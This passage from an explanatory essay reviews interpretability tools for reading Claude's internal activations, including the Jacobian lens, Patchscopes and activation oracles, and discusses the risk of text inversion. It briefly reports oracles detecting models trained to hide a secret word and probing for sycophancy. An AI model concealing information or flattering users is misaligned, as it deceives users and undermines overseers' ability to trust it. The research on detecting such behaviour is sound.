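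To test whether this small part affects what Claude can say, the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's direction into its J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of the squared length, and the rest. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another concept, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

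Swaps also changed unspoken steps in Claude's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". Similar swaps redirected the answer on 70% of 50 such questions.

Claude can also use information without this part of its activations. In one experiment, it read a Spanish passage, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those activations while it processed the question. Claude then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it.

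In a related test, Claude read a passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name the passage's tone. The word it predicted suited the tone, but the lens showed the tone's name at several positions in the passage only when the question asked for it. This is a single example, though passages that varied in dialect and formality gave the same pattern. If judgements about readers work this way, the lens might not show the model's judgement that Priya is hurt, even while the model is using that judgement to predict her reply.

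Evidence from sentiment classification supports the same conclusion. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. However, the researchers kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, which may have included answers such as "positive". The result suggests that sentiment classification doesn't depend much on the J-space, but not that the J-space lacks information about sentiment.

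In an experiment closer to a reader's response, the researchers asked Claude to describe the experience of someone who has just opened a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. When the researchers made a similar removal in fewer layers, Claude's descriptions were still detailed but read more like a log of events. Its descriptions of its own experience changed in the same way. The J-space therefore affects how vividly Claude describes feelings. However, the graders, which were also Claude models, judged only whether the language was experiential, not whether Claude had attributed the right feeling to the person with the letter.

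### What the lens shows as Claude reads

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the cheerful painkiller message. At "is" in "all my pain is gone", the assistant's top words for the dangerous dose included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the standard dose, they included "safe" and "maximum". In the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The assistant's words are about the danger rather than anyone's alarm, which fits the interpretation that the "terrified" vector represents an assessment of danger. The base model gave similar replies but tended to form such assessments only when the reply began.

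In nine other messages, a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. The researchers looked for the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". At least one of them ranked at or near the top while the assistant model was still processing the message, and this happened less in the base model.

The four words belong to different properties in the table at the start. "Sorry" and "sympathy" suit the reply Claude is about to write, while "grief" could name the user's feeling. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the best rank that any of the four words reached, so the result can't distinguish Claude's reply from the user's feeling. They interpret all four words as the assistant's reaction.

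A list of words also doesn't show how the words fit together. "Priya" and "hurt" might mean that Priya is hurt or that she has hurt someone. The researchers tried to solve this with an extension that trains a model to produce short phrases. On the painkiller message, it gave "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!", which connects the danger to the dose. The extension needs much more compute than the lens.

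### Asking another model about the activations

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to describe an activation. A researcher copies the activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. For Maya's message, the second prompt might be "Message: ? The sender feels", with the activation inserted at the question mark. The answer can be a whole sentence, but the model was not trained to interpret activations inserted this way.

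Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, provide that training. Their oracle is a copy of the model that they train further to answer questions about inserted activations. After its second layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling v = (0, 2) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

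The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had been given, including the tone it was supposed to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to hide something, although the oracles had never been trained on activations from such models. In one game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On all four main tasks, the best oracles matched or beat the earlier methods that examined internals, and on three they matched or beat every other method.

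An oracle's answer, like the model's own, can understate what it has detected. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (telling the user what they wanted to hear). It nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. But the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

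A model can also learn to explain itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their features encode, how their activations affect one another and which input words influence their output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, with correct answers taken from existing interpretability methods, the models could explain some new cases. A model generally explained itself better than a different model trained to explain it did, even when the other model was more capable. The researchers attribute this partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals.

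Such a model might learn to describe how much "finally" changed its prediction of Priya's reply, and researchers could check the description by deleting the word. But the model learns from other tools' explanations, so it may also learn their mistakes.

### Describing the text instead of the activation

The main danger is that a decoder describes the probable content of the text rather than the model's judgement of it. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. Activations from the end of the email to Priya contain a good deal of information about its wording. An oracle could work out that the email included something like "Thanks for finally sending the report" and then infer from those words that Priya would be hurt. Its answer would be plausible even if the original model had formed no judgement about her.

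Part of the oracles' training encourages this, because reconstructing the text helps them predict the tokens around an activation. The natural control is to ask the same question of a decoder that sees only the text, similar to the control Singh and colleagues used for self-reports. If that decoder does as well as the oracle, the oracle's success is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the text.

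Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison on the task of explaining why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored below 2.10 when it answered from the full text.

That is encouraging, but the text-only model didn't receive the oracle's training. Qwen3-8B computes the same activations when it reads the same text, so the oracle may just have learned to answer such questions better. A stricter control would be a second copy trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations.

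Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing secrets that appear nowhere in the text, so an oracle can't find them by reconstructing the conversation. The problem is harder to avoid with an ordinary email, because its words are often enough to predict how the recipient will feel.

Better training questions can also help. Bauer and colleagues had another model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions raised the oracle's average score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

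The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree on it. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. This filter would do little against text inversion, since all ten samples could draw the same conclusion from the same reconstructed email.

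Two decoders can also disagree about one activation. Gurnee and colleagues examined a conversation in which a user writes in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and Claude Opus 4.6 replies in Russian. An earlier study used a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. The descriptions indicated that Claude took the user to be Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The Jacobian lens showed no specifically Russian words at those positions. The lens may have missed something that single words don't capture, or the descriptions may have included something that wasn't in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training the two models together makes the second error more likely.

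### A test with two contexts

The text-only control would be most useful for studying reader response if the email stayed the same but Priya's reaction changed. Earlier messages could show in one conversation that "finally" is a running joke between her and the manager, and in another that she has just been blamed for a delay. Researchers would give the oracle only the activations from the email's tokens, and the text-only decoder only the email's text. The text-only decoder would have to give the same answer both times. If the oracle predicted amusement in the first conversation and hurt in the second, the activations would contain more than the email's wording.

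The oracle might still have recovered the joke and worked out Priya's reaction for itself. To check, researchers could steer the email's activations towards "hurt", then ask the oracle how Priya will feel and what the preceding text said. If only the answer about Priya changed, the oracle would be responding to something other than its reconstruction of the text. That would show that it can detect such a judgement when researchers add one, and they could then look for the judgement in unaltered emails.

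The oracle would also need training on questions about recipients, because the sentiment and tone questions in *Activation Oracles* concern only the text and the model's own reply. People who received the messages should supply the answers. If a language model supplied them by reading each message, the oracle would learn to reproduce a text-only analysis, and the control could no longer be used to distinguish the oracle's answers from such an analysis.
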